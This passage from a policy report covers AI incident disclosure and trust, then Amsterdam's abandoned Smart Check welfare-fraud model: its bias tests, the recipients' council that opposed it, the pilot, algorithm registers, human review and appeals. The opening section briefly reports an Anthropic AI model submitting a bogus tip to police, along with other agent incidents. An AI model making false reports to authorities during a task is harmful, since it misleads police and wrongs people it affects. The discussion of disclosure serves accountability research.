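| Who discovered the AI's role | Hugging Face recognised an AI attacker; OpenAI identified its own agents | Anthropic |
| When the developer told the victim | 21 July | 7 October |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic |

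Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were angry that they had heard nothing for months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline would hardly have shortened it. The deadlines in all the laws above start when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, or at least has reason to believe one occurred. A company that searches its records carefully will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't look. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage for careful companies by requiring developers to monitor what their models do on the internet and keep the records.

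Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked it not to. Both reasons are reasonable, but without the names journalists have nobody to ask. The public can check the story of the tip because the police spoke about it. For most of the other cases, the public has to accept Anthropic's assessment that the effect on the world was minimal. Some officials can check more than the public can, because Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the affected government agencies.

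Politicians have asked for some of what the reports leave out. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asks about the company's internal rules on when staff must tell its leaders, the people affected and the government about an incident. Outsiders could use those rules to judge whether a delay was a mistake or company policy. In November the European Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

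Investors may not be better placed to demand answers, even though US law requires listed companies to tell them about serious risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with such companies' filings, but it counted an incident as covered if the filing disclosed that type of risk, even if it didn't adequately describe what had happened. The study also had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's owner, Alphabet.

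### Whether candour earns trust

Someone who reads about the false tip should become more careful about letting Claude use real websites, but has less reason to distrust its translations or a rival's scan reader. People sometimes generalize more broadly than that. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) told participants about a mistake in a government service, made either by an algorithm or by a person. Participants who read about an algorithm's mistake were more likely to expect a different algorithm to fail than those who read about a person's mistake were to expect a different person to fail. One company's incident can therefore reduce trust in other companies, whether or not they deserve it.

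Research outside AI suggests that a company does better to disclose bad news itself. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered a company more credible when it disclosed its own crisis first. Kathleen Mazor and colleagues (2004) had 958 members of an American health plan read about medical errors. Those who read that the doctor had fully disclosed the error reported more trust and were less inclined to change doctors. Similarly, in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who used AI lost the most trust when someone else exposed their use of it.

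These experiments compare disclosing an incident with being found out. A company that expects nobody to find out faces a different choice, because disclosure would reduce trust in it and silence would not. Hugging Face would probably have kept looking for its attacker, but the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect Anthropic. If readers compare companies by the number of incidents they have published, they will favour those that do the least to find and disclose them.

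CSET's *AI Incident Collection* argues that incident databases can help build trust but don't do so automatically. Trust is warranted only if a company's reputation depends on what its systems did, not on how much of it became public. Outsiders can get closer to this by searching several companies' records in the same way. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so a company that has published none has probably had some too.

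## Involving the people a system decides about

Publishing a report of an incident can help others avoid the same mistake, but it comes too late for the victims. A government can also consult people about a system before using it on them, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, consulted a council that represented welfare recipients, tried it on real applications in 2023, and then abandoned it.

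### The childcare benefits scandal

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had good reason to be suspicious of such a model. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using software that gave risk scores to parents who applied to them for a childcare allowance, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families went into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

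The software helped select whom officials checked, but officials made the accusations and demanded the money back. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM* that parents sometimes had to produce several years of invoices and records of childcare hours. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among those with high scores. Nobody can now determine which decisions were based on the score alone.

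Amsterdam had no part in the childcare scheme, but people don't judge each system separately. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in AI also depends on the history of the institutions that use it.

### Building a fair model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, so the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city hoped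 to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model whose score people can trace back to individual facts. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher the city consulted, warned that the model could learn past investigators' prejudices from these records.

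Amsterdam decided that its welfare fraud model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for other applicants, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch.

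Both results are correct. The published figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the test were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes can't treat them equally by every measure. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly.

The developers then corrected the model by giving less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The developers did not correct for other groups, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

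The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. The table shows which group each method wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

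The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Deloitte had developed the risk model in the childcare scandal, according to Çapkurt, the Commission's vice-chair.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, opposed it. He argued that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, and one corrected for that could still discriminate against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The number of groups grows quickly as more characteristics are combined, and each group has fewer people in it, so some biases would be too hard to detect.

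### The council that said no

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. They explained the model's purpose, its data and the tests for bias, and answered questions. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

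In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as a person's year of birth as signs of risk. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It objected, too, that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

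The developers removed age and some other facts from the model, so the council did influence the design. But the city went ahead with the project. The city's elected councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month when officials had planned to start it.

### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June.) Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

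The bias seemed to have reversed, but this may have been partly chance. If about half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied, an unbiased model would still produce a gap of 22% or more between men and women in wrong flags about one time in eight. The city's own evaluation called the results on bias inconclusive, which seems fair.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one hardly changed. The city concluded in its evaluation that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports also reported that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The answer would have been much clearer if caseworkers had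 screened a random half of the applications.

The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases in its training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have flagged fewer people by requiring a higher score, but this would not explain why the bias changed direction.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

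Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable. The caseworkers who took over again would also fail the city's test, since the city's own analysis had found them biased. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Why a better explanation would not have helped

The people who built Smart Check compared it with caseworkers. Somebody has to decide which applications to check, and caseworkers make biased decisions that are harder to examine than a model's. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. If a model sends fewer people to investigators by mistake than caseworkers do, and spreads those mistakes more evenly, rejecting it harms applicants.

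The council questioned whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all, which seemed disproportionate given the pilot's numbers. If 3% of the 1,582 applicants were committing fraud, there would be about 47 of them. Even if Smart Check had caught them all, almost nine out of ten people it flagged would not have been committing fraud. The builders could reply that the model also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, and that a flag led first to a desk check, not a home visit.

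A good experiment could settle whether the model was better than caseworkers, but neither an experiment nor a better explanation could settle whether suspicion is the right way to treat people who ask for help. Suppose the city tells an applicant, "We flagged your application because you have had four addresses and received benefits before." Even if this is accurate, the applicant can still object that moving house is no reason to suspect anyone.

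De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. This resembles the deficit model because it attributes the opposition to a flaw in the opponents. But the council understood Smart Check well enough to identify a variable that the developers then removed, and a better explanation might have given it more to object to.

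The council's position is also consistent. When journalists told van der Vliet that caseworkers were biased too, she replied that her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and the distrust recipients face. The city could not grant all of this, because national law obliges it to penalise people who break the rules. So rejecting the algorithm left applicants with the caseworkers rather than the system the council wanted.

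In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that it might be better to prevent fraud. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

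Amsterdam's city government has since written that it wants to treat a welfare application as a request for help, after years of often concentrating on checking. This is close to what the council had asked for, though it is only a stated intention.

### Consultation before the choice

The council's advice changed the variables in Smart Check but not the decision to build it. By the time the city asked for advice, staff had worked on the system for two years, and abandoning it would have forced its supporters to admit that the work was wasted. Consultation easily becomes a formality when officials have already chosen a system and ask only how to improve it.

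The city nevertheless says on its platform that citizen participation played a "crucial role". It notes that the elected councillors who confirmed the end of the project in April 2024 shared the Participation Council's concerns. But Groot Wassink had stopped the project because of the results on bias. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite the Participation Council's advice.

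Officials who poll only the general public can misjudge how the people a system decides about view it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about decisions on benefits. Participants chose between a human official, who might take eight weeks, and a faster AI system with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to choose the AI. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when offered money for correct guesses. Recipients judged the other group's views more accurately.

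These choices were hypothetical, and a person who needs money next week might decide differently. But the result is a good reason to ask recipients themselves and to report their answers separately, because the average of a general survey could hide their objections.

A city should therefore consult people while it can still decide against using a system, and publish its answer to each objection. It need not give recipients a veto, because taxpayers and future applicants also have an interest in the result. But if the recipients' council advises against a system, elected councillors should have to vote on the system before any trial. In Amsterdam, that vote would have taken place in 2022, before the city had spent money on a pilot.

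Consultation also depends on having a group to consult, and in January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement did not work properly. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) doesn't mention Smart Check. In it, the city promised to create a new system and, until then, to consult organisations that represent recipients, although no local law would set out how.

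### Public registers of algorithms

The Dutch government runs the Algorithm Register, a public register in which its agencies describe the algorithms they use. In June 2026 it contained 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) credits Amsterdam with contributing to the register's success.

The number of entries is a poor measure of whether the register helps anyone. When the register had about 1,000 entries, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. In December 2025, Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* reported that the ten largest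 municipalities did not have their own algorithm inventories in good order. The digital rights group wants compulsory registration.

*Algorithm Registers*, a study of the Dutch registers, found that public bodies choose what to disclose, and that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. It calls them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". They may be meaningful because officials who have to describe an algorithm may think harder about whether to use it. *Dutch Comfort*, an earlier commentary on city registers, was harsher, warning of "ethics theater".

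The register entry for Smart Check shows how an entry can mislead. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* marks the model as out of use since September 2023, but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judging applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project, but the entry doesn't include the results of the pilot, so a reader could wonder why the city stopped.

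The most controversial algorithms may also be missing. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, lets agencies omit algorithms that select people for checks, or hide the risk factors, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but welfare recipients need to know about these algorithms most.

At journalists' request, Amsterdam disclosed the code and several versions of the model, far more than the register contains. Because privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, outsiders could check the claims about fairness, which nobody can do from a description. A register would be more useful if each entry included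 test results and named someone outsiders could ask to run such tests.

### Human review

Governments often promise that a person will check what an algorithm recommends, but the childcare scandal shows that this promise may mean little. A 2023 investigation by the accounting firm PwC, which Çapkurt cites, found that officials knew an application had a high risk score but not why. They reviewed each case, but some told PwC that they may have searched the parents' documents extra carefully to confirm the score.

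Amsterdam tried to prevent this. Staff who received a flagged application had training in how to interpret the data. They saw the three facts that had contributed most to the score and worked through a checklist of six questions before passing the application on. A second employee investigated it if necessary, and a third made the final decision. This was a much better process, though the published accounts don't show how often the first reviewer disagreed with the model.

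That number alone would be hard to interpret, because reviewers who almost always agree with the model may be careless, or the model may be good. The city could test the reviewers by mixing in some applications that the model had not flagged, without saying which. If reviewers send these to investigators nearly as often as flagged ones, they are probably finding something suspicious in almost any application they review. The city should not let the test itself lead to any home visits.

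Like a lender, an agency might add a human reviewer who changes nothing, to avoid the European rules on fully automated decisions. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that agencies may select people for checks by risk score without a special law if, among other conditions, a person makes a meaningful judgement before there are any consequences. The state's lawyers had taken a stricter view a few months earlier, and Çapkurt considers the authority's advice questionable. An agency that follows the advice should have to prove that its reviewers affect its decisions.

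### Appeals

Letting people appeal a decision after it is made may do little to increase their trust in an AI system. In the US and UK surveys, researchers told some participants that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human official. This raised trust only slightly and hardly changed people's views on using AI for benefits decisions. The appeal was hypothetical, so the surveys couldn't measure how a fast, successful appeal would affect those views or people's trust.

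An appeal can also fail to cover the harm. The city had built Smart Check to reduce the harm of unnecessary investigations. Under Dutch law, people can generally appeal a formal decision, such as a refusal of benefits, but a flag from the model was only a step towards one. Someone whose payments were delayed by an investigation, but who then got the full amount, would have had no refusal to appeal.

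People also need to know why officials selected them for an extra check. The highest Dutch court for social security cases requires public bodies to be able to explain that choice. Amsterdam told applicants on the form that it was using Smart Check, but Çapkurt could not establish from the published documents whether the city told people why the model had flagged them.

Applicants could refuse to let Smart Check process their data, and none did. This is poor evidence that they freely consented or were satisfied, because a person who needs money for rent may not read the form closely, or may fear that refusing will look suspicious. New York's small number of complaints about hiring software also suggested that people who don't use a right aren't necessarily satisfied.

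A successful appeal may change nothing for others. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court, but welfare investigators kept their broad powers. An agency can learn more from appeals if it records the reason for each successful one and looks for the same mistake in the cases of people who did not appeal. It should also tell everyone it investigates, including those it clears, why it chose them and how to complain.
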